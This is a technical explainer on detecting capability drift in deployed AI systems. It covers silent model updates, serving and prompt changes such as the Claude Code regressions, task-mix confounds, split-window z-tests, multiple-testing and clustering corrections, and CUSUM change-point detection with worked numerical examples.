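# Detecting capability drift in deployed AI systems: split-window statistics, sequential change-point methods and recalibration

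## What capability drift is and what a detector must decide

Capability drift is a change over time in how well a deployed AI system performs the same kind of task. A coding assistant that used to complete eight requests in ten may get worse and complete seven, or improve and complete nine. Developers test their systems before release, and customers, researchers and regulators rely on the results for months, although the results describe the system only as it was when tested. Drift detection means using a stream of later results to notice that the old measurement no longer holds. The statistics behind it are older than AI, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces the earliest results to Shewhart and Page, who worked on industrial quality control.

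A deployed system is a model together with its prompts, tools such as web search, serving software and settings. The model is a function with learned numerical weights. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The provider gives it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede whatever the user types. Customers use the system through an app or an API, an interface for other programs. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the model from the system, and observe that the learned part is commonly only a small part of what runs in production.

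Related literatures use different terms for similar problems. "Concept drift" usually means a change in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that a deployed language model can also drift elsewhere, including in its tools, the documents it retrieves and its refusal policy. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can break an application's expectations of a model, as distinct from temporary fluctuations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) applies "capability drift" more narrowly, to systems whose weights keep changing after release as they learn from users. The weights of current large language models instead stay frozen between discrete updates,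 so a good deal of today's drift comes in steps that can be dated to a specific change.

### What can change

The most obvious thing that can change is the model's weights. Providers sell access to models by name, and they can change the model behind a name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` kept its name through ten documented model releases in nineteen months. All nine companies offered some dated or versioned names, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. An outsider who suspects a change therefore often has only the system's behaviour to go on. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)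 cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This was a change in conduct more than in capability, but an unchanged name does not guarantee unchanged capability either.

Serving software can change a model's results even when its weights stay the same. To save money, a host may quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a stated low-precision format, while Groq, another host, served the same weights without disclosing the precision.

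For prompts and settings there is an unusually well-documented case from spring 2026. Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, had complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium.
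- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant kept losing the record of why it had done things.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies.

The API was unaffected throughout. Each change reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked to users like a vague, inconsistent decline.

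Tools and the wider environment lie partly outside the owner's control. This matters most for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Many agents rely on stored procedures, called skills, and *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts drift detection as one stage in a skill's life. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) explains that a skill may be correct when written and fail later because a service, software package or data format it depends on has changed. Monitoring the environment directly is difficult because most changes are harmless. An alert on every new version number produces mostly false alarms, and heavy filtering misses real breakage.

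The measured score can also change when the system and its tools have not. The scorer may change. Many teams use a second model, called a judge, to grade the answers, and *Who Drifted* (2026) is about telling a worse system from a changed judge. Users may also start bringing different tasks, which is probably the easiest cause to mistake for a change in capability.

### When only the tasks have changed

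Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. In the first month, 75% of the tasks are easy, so the average success rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. In the second month, users bring equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, so the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The average has fallen by ten percentage points, although the system is as good at each kind of task as it was before.

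Missing a real decline is worse than raising a false alarm, because nobody investigates an average that hasn't changed. If success falls by 0.06 on both easy and hard tasks in a month when the share of easy tasks rises to nine in ten, the easier mix can offset the drop and leave the average unchanged.

| | Share of easy tasks | Success on easy | Success on hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 75% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
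| Harder mix, same system | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Easier mix, worse system | 90% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Comparing results within each class of task removes both errors, because the second row then matches the first exactly and the third row is plainly worse. Repeatedly giving the system a fixed set of probe tasks also removes them, because the mix of tasks stays constant.

Where neither is possible, an analyst can reweight by applying the old success rates to the new mix to predict an average. For the second row the prediction is 0.70, which matches the dashboard, so the new mix accounts for the whole change. For the third it is 0.86, which is 0.06 above the observed 0.80. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, state the general rule that a change in average performance is the sum of a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed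 outcomes on the same inputs. In the third row those parts are +0.06 and −0.06, so they cancel. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes a similar split for an employment predictor trained on data from West Virginia and applied to Maryland. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns credit-risk models, first reweights the older sample to match the current population, because the borrowers themselves may have become harder to tell apart.

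Comparing results within classes works only if the classes are well chosen. If the second month's "hard" tasks are harder than the first's, a smaller version of the original error remains. Finer classes help, but each holds fewer results and gives a noisier estimate. Coarse classes can hide differences between the cases they group together. Singh and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, where the small overall gap may conceal a large one for some group of patients.

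### What a detector can read

Live outcomes are records of real use, such as a passed test, a reopened support ticket or a complaint. They need no extra requests to the system and they cover what people do with it, but they also change whenever the task mix shifts. The true outcome may arrive late or never (a code change can look fine for weeks before it breaks something), so teams fall back on proxies, and Naveed and colleagues list the validation of proxies among the field's open needs. Small faults are also hard to detect in an average. If a fault halves success on 2% of requests, an average of 0.80 falls only to 0.792. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation, reports a production incident in which the affected items made up so little of the traffic that overall click rates could easily have hidden it. In March 2026, Anthropic similarly could not at first distinguish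 the complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in user feedback.

Scores on probe tasks are the most direct measure of capability, but each round of testing costs money and covers only the tasks in the set. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of sampling 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour at $332 a year, at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. Long agent tasks cost far more per question. A limited set can also miss a regression. Anthropic tested its system-prompt line internally for several weeks and saw no regression, but a broader set of evaluations, run during the later investigation, showed a 3% drop on one of them. Abraham and Bucknall add two difficulties for outsiders. A provider may tune its system to a known set of probes while the system drifts on other tasks, and six of the nine providers have terms of service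 that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it.

Checking token probabilities costs much less. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, request one token back, and compare the averages of these logarithms between dates. Hourly sampling costs $0.14 a year, and in their experiments it detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these values. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output tokens.

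A shifted token probability shows that something changed, but not whether the system now performs better or worse. This stream also covers only the endpoint that receives the request. Since the Claude Code changes left the API alone, a monitor sending one-token requests to that API would not have detected them. It seems sensible to treat changes in token probabilities and live outcomes mainly as reasons to run the probe tasks, and to use the probe results to decide whether capability has changed. The evidence for any such arrangement is thin, though. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluated it in live production and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

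### Alarming early and alarming wrongly

All three streams are noisy even when nothing changes, because the same version of a model sometimes answers a repeated question differently. A detector has to separate drift from this noise, and a few statistical terms describe how well it does so.

Suppose a system has a long-run success rate of 0.80, and we group its outcomes into weekly blocks of 100. The mean of each block is its fraction of successes, which varies around 0.80 by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. It is 0.04 for blocks of 100 and 0.02 for blocks of 400, because halving it takes four times the data. The null hypothesis is that the success rate is still 0.80. A detector raises an alarm when the results would be too surprising if that were true.

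One simple rule raises an alarm when a block's success rate is two or more standard errors from 0.80, which means 72 or fewer successes out of 100, or 88 or more. An unchanged system will produce such a block about 6% of the time by chance. Each of these is a false alarm, and weekly blocks produce about three a year. The average run length, which is the mean number of outcomes before a false alarm when nothing changes, is about 1,700 here.

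Suppose the success rate drops to 0.70 at the start of a block. The first block after the drop has about a 70% chance of triggering the rule, so the detection delay, the number of outcomes between the change and the alarm, averages about 140. Widening the limits to three standard errors makes false alarms rare but roughly doubles the delay.

| Alarm when successes in 100 are | Average run length | False alarms a year | Mean delay after a fall to 0.70 |
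|---|---|---|---|
| 72 or fewer, or 88 or more | about 1,700 outcomes | about 3 | about 140 outcomes |
| 68 or fewer, or 92 or more | about 25,000 outcomes | about 0.2 | about 270 outcomes |

Every detector must trade detection speed against false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream whose mean shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector catches the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would react to the shift sooner, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112. Better statistics can improve this tradeoff, but no choice of threshold removes it.

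Researchers also differ on which kind of error to limit. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), some require a long average run length and accept that a false alarm will eventually occur, while others cap the probability of a false alarm, which often delays detection.

The right threshold depends on what people must do after an alarm. A team that can roll back a prompt in minutes can tolerate three false alarms a year, while a regulator who repeats a full safety evaluation after each alarm probably cannot. The size of the change also matters, because with enough data a detector will flag a drop from 0.80 to 0.799. Singh and colleagues warn that alarms over negligible shifts lead to alarm fatigue, so they require the user to state in advance how large a change must be to count.

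The block rule above has two defects that better detectors address. First, it treats the old rate of 0.80 as exact, although in practice that rate is estimated from a limited number of results. Comparing one half of a log with the other allows for the noise in both. Second, it judges each block separately, so four weeks in a row at 74 successes would never trigger it, although together they are strong evidence of a decline. A running total such as CUSUM accumulates that evidence from one result to the next.

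## A log of task outcomes compared half against half

The log in this section is fictional. An agent attempts 400 tasks of the same kind, one after another, and an automatic test marks each as a success or a failure. For the first 200 tasks, the agent's chance of success is 0.80. Then something changes, perhaps a tool or a prompt, and from task 201 onwards the chance is 0.65. The people reading the log don't know these rates or when the change happened.

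A simple way to look for a change is to split a window of results in the middle and compare the two halves. For example, a window covering tasks 101 to 300 might have 80 successes in the older half and 65 in the newer half, the counts expected from the true rates. The success rate has fallen by 0.15. Whether that is a large drop depends on how much two halves differ when nothing has changed.

A real agent's results can vary quite a lot between runs even when the agent hasn't changed. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) ran one unchanged financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions, with the same judge scoring every run. Between one run and the next, 15 to 28 of the scoring criteria flipped. The study's automated tuning loop would by default accept any modification that raised the pass rate by one point in a single run, but the agent's pass rate moved by that much without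 any modification.

The split-window statistic therefore divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (old mean − new mean) / standard error

Under the null hypothesis both halves share a single success rate, so the usual formula estimates that rate, p, from all the results together. With n pass/fail results in each half,

standard error = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is 145/200, or 0.725, and the standard error is √(2 × 0.725 × 0.275 / 100) = 0.063, so z is 0.15 / 0.063, or 2.4. If nothing has changed and the results are independent, z varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 and lands beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. A team that uses this two-sided 5% limit would raise an alarm at 2.4. A large negative z would mean the agent had improved.

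For halves of different lengths, 1/n_old + 1/n_new replaces 2/n in the formula.

### How long each half must be

The standard error shrinks as the halves get longer, so the same drop produces a larger z. The table assumes that the log is split exactly where the change occurs.

| Results in each half | Standard error | Expected z | Chance that z exceeds 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.089 | 1.7 | 39% |
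| 100 | 0.063 | 2.4 | 66% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 3.4 | 92% |

The last column is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change. The observed z varies by chance around the expected z, so with 100 outcomes in each half, the test misses this drop about a third of the time.

Analysts commonly aim for 80% power. The length this requires follows from two facts about the normal distribution. To trigger the alarm, z must exceed 1.96. A normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 comes out higher than its mean minus 0.84 in 80% of cases. The expected z must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting the expected z to 2.80 and solving for n gives

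n = 2.80² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 135

so each half needs about 135 results. (This version uses each half's own variance. The pooled variance gives 139.) Since the fall enters the formula squared, smaller changes get expensive quickly. For a fall half as large, from 0.80 to 0.725, each half needs about 500 results. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, makes the general point that for any amount of data there is some shift too small to find. Its response is to control false alarms first and to accept that a detector will miss mild changes, which usually matter less anyway.

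Long halves also delay the alarm. With 135 results per half, z reaches its expected peak 135 tasks after the change, which is almost a week for an agent that completes 20 tasks a day. With 500 per half, it takes 25 days. Halves of 50 would fill in two and a half days, but they would miss the fall in our log about six times in ten. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) reports the same lag in DriftInspector, a detector that compares a sliding current window with a reference window. DriftInspector's signal trailed the real change as altered data gradually filled the current window, and the delay depended partly on the window's length.

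A common mistake is to divide the difference by the standard deviation of the individual results, which is √(0.725 × 0.275) = 0.447 here. The quotient, 0.15 / 0.447 = 0.34, is an effect size of the Cohen's d type, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. It measures how large the fall is and stays at about 0.34 however many results come in, whereas z grows with the square root of n. A detector that applies a limit of 2 to the effect size will never raise an alarm. Even if the agent fell from 0.80 to zero, the pooled formula would give only 1.6. The opposite mistake is to read z as a measure of size. With 20,000 results per half, a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 has an expected z of 2.5, slightly higher than the z for the much larger fall in our log, which has 100 results per half. It makes sense to report both z and the effect size.

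The method is simple and sound for a single comparison planned in advance. For example, a team that will replace a prompt on a known date can decide beforehand to compare the last 140 tasks under the old prompt with the first 140 under the new one. Anyone can check the result from four counts, and the actual false-alarm rate matches the stated 5% as long as the tasks are comparable and the results independent. When the counts are small or the rates are close to 0 or 1, Fisher's exact test makes the same comparison without relying on the normal approximation.

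This test goes by several names, which makes the literature hard to search. In statistics textbooks, the calculation above is called a two-proportion z-test, while the usual terms in the drift literature are two-sample or two-window tests. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) calls the two halves the reference and detection windows. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a family of window-based detectors, including ADWIN, KSWIN and WSTD. KSWIN and WSTD replace the z-test with other two-sample tests, and ADWIN also selects the point at which to split the data.

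### When the window moves past the change

Most of the method's problems appear when a team uses it as a monitor, sliding the window forward and repeating the calculation as results arrive. The team can then choose the older block in several ways. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, who work on drift at the online retailer Trendyol, distinguish two of them in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026). A moving reference sits immediately before the recent window and slides along with it, while a fixed reference stays in place. A third option is a growing reference, which keeps every result up to the start of the recent window.

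The choice of reference hardly matters until the older block includes tasks from after the change. The table gives the expected z at five points in our log. The recent window is always the latest 100 tasks, and the fixed reference is tasks 1 to 100.

| Tasks completed | Adjacent halves of 100 | Fixed reference | Growing reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
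| 350 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

With adjacent halves, the signal fades as soon as the older half starts to fill with results from after the change. By task 400 both halves come from the worse agent, so their expected failure rates are the same. The expected z is above 1.96 only from about task 282 to task 316. If a team checked at tasks 260 and 360, the expected values would be 1.5 and 0.9, and the team could easily conclude that the agent had not changed while it went on failing 35% of its tasks. A growing reference loses its signal for the same reason, but more slowly.

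A slow decline is even harder to detect by comparing adjacent halves. Suppose the success rate falls evenly from 0.80 to 0.60 over 2,000 tasks. The centres of two adjacent halves of 100 are 100 tasks apart, so their expected success rates differ by only 0.01. The expected z stays at about 0.2 throughout the decline, and the alarm goes off barely more often than for an unchanged agent. Comparing the latest 100 tasks with the first 100 instead makes the decline detectable, because the difference keeps growing. The expected z passes 1.96 after about 1,300 tasks and reaches 2.9 by the end.

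Longer adjacent halves would also work. Two halves of 1,000 tasks have an expected z of 4.9, but only once all 2,000 tasks are in. Leaving a gap between the halves also helps. With 1,000 tasks between halves of 100, the expected z during the slide rises to about 1.7. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* notes that the gap's length is hard to set, because a poor choice can make the test miss some drifts.

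One problem with a fixed reference is that any luck in the original sample affects every later comparison. An agent with a true success rate of 0.80 will produce 88 or more successes in 100 tasks about one time in forty. If a team adopts a block with 88 successes as its reference, the agent will exceed the 1.96 limit in about a quarter of all later windows, even if it never changes. Someone also has to replace the reference after every change the team accepts, or the alarm will keep going off for that change. A longer reference reduces the first problem and makes the test more sensitive. If the reference covers all 200 of the early tasks in our log, the expected z for the latest 100 rises from 2.4 to 2.8.

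Comparing two halves of a log can miss repeating patterns entirely. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) works out which changes each arrangement of windows would miss even with unlimited data. Adjacent windows miss any pattern that repeats with the length of the window. If an agent does worse at weekends and each half covers exactly one week, each half contains one weekend and the averages agree. A fixed reference window misses the same patterns if their average equals the reference average. A growing reference window can miss only changes that happen before the first comparison. These predictions held, with one exception, in simulated streams of 1,000 points.

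This insensitivity can be useful, because a team may not want an alarm every weekend. Hinder and colleagues also looked for a leak in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. They mostly detected weekends when they used one-day windows, and mainly detected the leak when they used one-week windows.

### A threshold taken from halves of another size

It is reasonable to compare a long reference window with a short recent one, but the alarm limit has to match their sizes. For success rates, the formula with 1/n_old + 1/n_new accounts for both sizes. More complicated statistics may have no formula, so analysts set the limit by repeatedly splitting a sample of known-good results into two halves and recording how much the halves differ by chance.

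Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated what goes wrong when the halves used to set an alarm limit differ in size from the windows compared later. Their monitor turns each piece of an agent's written reasoning into a list of 128 numbers. It averages 500 such lists from a validation period to form a baseline, then measures how far the average of the latest 100 lies from it. They set the limit by splitting the 500 into two halves of 250, aiming for false alarms in 5% of checks, but the monitor then flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time.

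The cause is the extra noise in a window of only 100. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in calibration and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in use, which is 50% higher. For a single success rate, the same mistake would raise false alarms from 5% to about 11%. The effect is far larger with 128 numbers because their chance variations largely average out. The distance between the two averages is then almost the same every time when nothing has changed, so a 50% increase in the variance of the difference pushes nearly every check over the limit.

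Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed the monitor by drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the known-good data, so that the calibration matched the real comparison. In their simulation, all ten unchanged agents then stayed within the limit, and the monitor flagged all seven altered ones. These results are weak evidence about real agents, because the simulated agents were synthetic vectors and the alterations were large. The arithmetic behind the earlier false alarms applies to any detector calibrated the original way.

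### Checking again and again

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one check. If a team makes 20 checks that share no data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A sliding window that moves forward by one task shares almost all its data with the previous window, so each extra check adds less risk than a check on new data would. A false alarm is still practically certain if monitoring goes on long enough. In the experiments in *Who Drifted*, a rolling z-test repeated after every result raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

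Checking several measures at once has the same effect. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) describes a test that randomly split repeated runs of the same coding agent into two groups and compared them on six measures of how the agent worked, such as the number of actions it took. Since both groups came from one agent, any detected difference was a false alarm. The three measures with published rates each gave false alarms in 6% to 7% of comparisons. At least one of the six measures gave a false alarm in 30.5% of comparisons, close to the 31% expected from six independent checks with a 6% false alarm rate.

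Moving the cut until the difference looks largest is also a form of repeated checking. In simulations by Glazer (2025, *Tractable Algorithms for Changepoint Detection in Player Performance Metrics*), this raised the false-alarm rate to about one in two.

The standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the checks. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% over 20 checks allows each check only 0.25%, which raises the limit from 1.96 to 3.02. With 100 results in each half, this stricter limit cuts the peak chance of catching the fall in our log from 66% to 26%, and reaching 80% power takes about 257 results per half instead of 135.

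The correction also loses some power when successive windows overlap, because it doesn't account for the data they share. A more basic problem is that the team must state the number of checks in advance, which is impossible when monitoring is open-ended. Pullu and colleagues, whose windows either overlapped or shared one reference, concluded that the nominal 5% no longer had a clear meaning in their scans. They instead reported how often the detectors found real changes and how often they raised false alarms.

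### Results that resemble their neighbours

The standard error formula assumes that results are independent. Agents' results often come in groups that succeed or fail together, such as ten requests from one customer or an afternoon of tasks during a network outage. A hundred such results carry less information than a hundred independent ones, and the formula does not account for this difference.

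Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. The expression under the root is called the design effect.

Suppose the tasks in our log arrive in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of 1.34. The 100 results in each half carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. With the right standard error, the expected z at the change falls from 2.4 to 1.8. With the ordinary formula, z will exceed the 1.96 limit 14% of the time even if the agent hasn't changed.

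*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on real evaluation results. The clearest case is GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval stayed about as wide, but it contained the true score in only 51% of draws, down from 99%.

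Variants of one template are an extreme case, with a correlation of about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even a correlation this small matters when the groups are large. When Qiu took 40 tasks from two repositories, the standard deviation was 1.25 times that of 40 tasks chosen at random, so the 40 tasks gave only as much information as about 26 random ones.

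A team can estimate ρ from earlier results if those results cover enough groups. Qiu did this with a pilot sample and widened the intervals accordingly, which brought coverage for single-attempt success rates back to between 93% and 98%. A drift monitor could use a long stretch of results from before any suspected change as its pilot.

Repeating the same probe tasks in both halves also helps, because differences in difficulty between tasks then largely cancel in the comparison. But repeats are a poor substitute for new tasks. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) warns that repeated queries to one model are not independent observations, and that tests which treat them as independent raise too many false alarms. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method.

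Some sources of error do not shrink with more results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) accounts for the variation that the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt add to judge-scored evaluations. In its safety and political-ideology examples, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this variation, so the true uncertainty was two to three times what an analyst would have reported. Adding items narrows the ordinary confidence interval but does not reduce this variation, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true value as the data grow.

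A judge that is equally strict in both halves lowers both means by a similar amount, so most of its error cancels when the means are subtracted. The error no longer cancels this way if the judge or its prompt changes between the halves, and collecting more tasks does not fix that.

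## The same log read one outcome at a time

Anyone who compares two halves of a log has to decide when to check it and where to split it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, needs neither decision. It scores each task as its result arrives, adds the score to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The 400-task log is a good first test because the agent's success rate changes only once, falling from 0.80 to 0.65 after task 200.

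### Scoring a single task

The score measures how strongly one result suggests that the agent has got worse. An agent with a success rate of 0.80 fails on 20% of its tasks, and an agent with a rate of 0.65 fails on 35%. A failure is therefore 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75 times as likely to come from the worse agent, while a success is only 0.65 / 0.80 = 0.81 times as likely. These quotients are likelihood ratios. If results are independent, the ratio for a whole series is the product of the ratios for its members, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

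score for a failure = ln(0.35 / 0.20) = +0.560

score for a success = ln(0.65 / 0.80) = −0.208

One failure offsets about 2.7 successes, so the total stays level on average if the agent fails on 27% of its tasks, which is between the old failure rate and the new one.

Simply adding up the scores from the first task onwards would work badly. An unchanged agent loses about 0.054 per task on average, so by task 200 the sum would be near −11. After the change it would gain about 0.061 per task and would need almost 180 tasks just to get back to zero. CUSUM prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

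S = max(0, previous S + score)

The table follows ten invented results through this rule.

| Task | Result | Previous S + score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −0.21 | 0 |
| 2 | failure | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | success | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | success | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | success | −0.06 | 0 |
| 6 | failure | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 7 | failure | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 8 | success | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 9 | failure | 1.47 | 1.47 |
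| 10 | success | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The reset discards old successes, which are not evidence of whether the agent has changed since. *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the field by Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), derives that with this reset, S always equals the largest sum of scores over any unbroken stretch of results ending with the latest one, or zero if all those sums are negative. Here the best stretch is tasks 6 to 10, whose scores add up to 1.26, while all ten tasks give only 0.99. CUSUM in effect tries every possible change point and keeps the one that fits best, although it stores only a single number. It estimates that the change happened when S was last zero.

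A total of 1.26 is weak evidence, because an agent that still succeeds at 80% of tasks has about a 12% chance of failing at least four out of ten.

### Drift and threshold

CUSUM works because the mean score changes sign when the agent gets worse:

before the change: 0.20 × 0.560 − 0.80 × 0.208 = −0.054

after the change: 0.35 × 0.560 − 0.65 × 0.208 = +0.061

The second number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It is the average evidence that each result from the worse agent supplies against the old rate, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Xie and colleagues note that the mean score before the change is minus the divergence of the old distribution from the new one. The two means differ in size because the divergence isn't symmetric. For a fall half as large, from 0.80 to 0.725, the divergence is 0.016, about a quarter of the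 value for the full fall. The sample size needed to compare two halves of the log grew roughly fourfold for the same reduction in the fall.

The threshold sets the false-alarm rate. A threshold of ln 1000, or about 6.9, guarantees an average run length, the mean number of tasks before a false alarm, of at least 1,000. If the agent hasn't changed, the likelihood ratio computed from any one starting point has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. Bartroff and Tartakovsky reproduce a theorem by Gary Lorden that converts this probability into an average run length. If a test has at most probability α of ever giving a false alarm, and a team starts a new copy of it at every result, the first false alarm takes at least 1/α results on average.

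After the change, the total rises by an average of 0.061 per task and has to reach 6.9, so the delay is about 6.9 / 0.061, or 113 tasks.

This threshold is very conservative, with an actual average run length of about 25,000 tasks for these two success rates. The guarantee is based on counting every task as a new chance for a false alarm, but these chances overlap heavily because a cluster of chance failures that pushes the sum over the threshold from one starting point usually does so from neighbouring ones too. The team can instead simulate many logs from an agent with a fixed success rate of 0.80 and lower the threshold until false alarms come every 1,000 tasks on average, which happens at about 3.8.

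| Threshold | Average run length | Mean delay after the fall to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9, from the guarantee | about 25,000 tasks | about 100 tasks |
| 3.8, calibrated | about 1,000 tasks | about 50 tasks |

(The mean delay in the first row is a little under 113 because the simple division ignores the resets, each of which saves the total from going negative.)

The calibrated threshold halves the delay, but it has about a one in six chance of raising a false alarm during the 200 good tasks at the start of this log. With the higher threshold, that chance is under 1%. The delays also vary a lot. With a threshold of 6.9, their standard deviation is roughly 60 tasks, and in somewhat under 10% of logs there would be no alarm before task 400.

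This total responds only to declines. To detect an improvement, a team runs a second total with scores that favour a higher rate. For a rise to 0.90, for example, the second total adds 0.12 for each success and subtracts 0.69 for each failure. Running both totals produces more false alarms: if each has an average run length of 2,000 tasks, the average for the pair is about 1,000.

### Why 113 tasks and 135 per half are different quantities

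The 113 results for CUSUM and the 135 per side (270 in total) for a comparison of halves are not directly comparable. A single planned comparison, split exactly at the change, needs 135 results per side to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 113 is the average wait for detection when CUSUM runs continuously and the time of the change isn't known in advance. The false-alarm limits also differ, since the planned comparison allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, while CUSUM allows one false alarm in at least 1,000 tasks.

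A good part of CUSUM's apparent speed also comes from treating the earlier success rate as known, at 0.80. The comparison of halves estimates both success rates from the log, so noise in the older half reduces its power. With the same assumption as CUSUM, a planned test would need only about 63 recent results for 80% power.

A fair comparison gives both detectors the same baseline and average run length. The block rule alarms when a block of 100 tasks has 68 or fewer successes, or 92 or more. Like CUSUM, it takes the baseline of 0.80 as known and has an average run length of about 25,000 tasks. If the success rate falls to 0.65 at the start of a block, the block rule needs about 130 tasks on average to detect the fall, against about 100 for CUSUM. It takes longer when the rate falls partway through a block, because that block includes tasks from before the fall. The comparison is still slightly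 biased towards CUSUM, since some of the block rule's false alarms come from its upper limit, which is there to detect improvements.

### The best possible delay

When E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954, he proposed judging it by its average run length, both when nothing has changed and when the process has been bad from the start. He did not prove that CUSUM was the best available method, and Xie and colleagues describe its origin as heuristic.

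The first proof came from Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. No detector has the shortest delay for every possible change point, so Lorden judged each one by its worst case. For every change point, and every history of results before it, one works out the mean delay, and the largest of these values is the detector's score. For CUSUM the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero just as the change arrives. Lorden showed that if the average run length must be at least γ, no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

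ln γ / (Kullback–Leibler divergence)

and that CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ achieves it. Both statements are asymptotic, meaning that the ratio between the true value and the formula approaches 1 as γ grows without limit.

For the log, with γ = 1,000, the formula again gives a delay of 113 tasks. The calibrated CUSUM has the same γ and a delay of about 50 tasks, so 113 is not a minimum. The asymptotic formula leaves out terms that are still large at a run length of 1,000.

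*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved, without taking a limit, that a CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly the required run length has the smallest possible worst-case delay for that run length. So if false alarms may come no more often than every 1,000 tasks, no detector can have a delay shorter than about 50 tasks on Lorden's measure.

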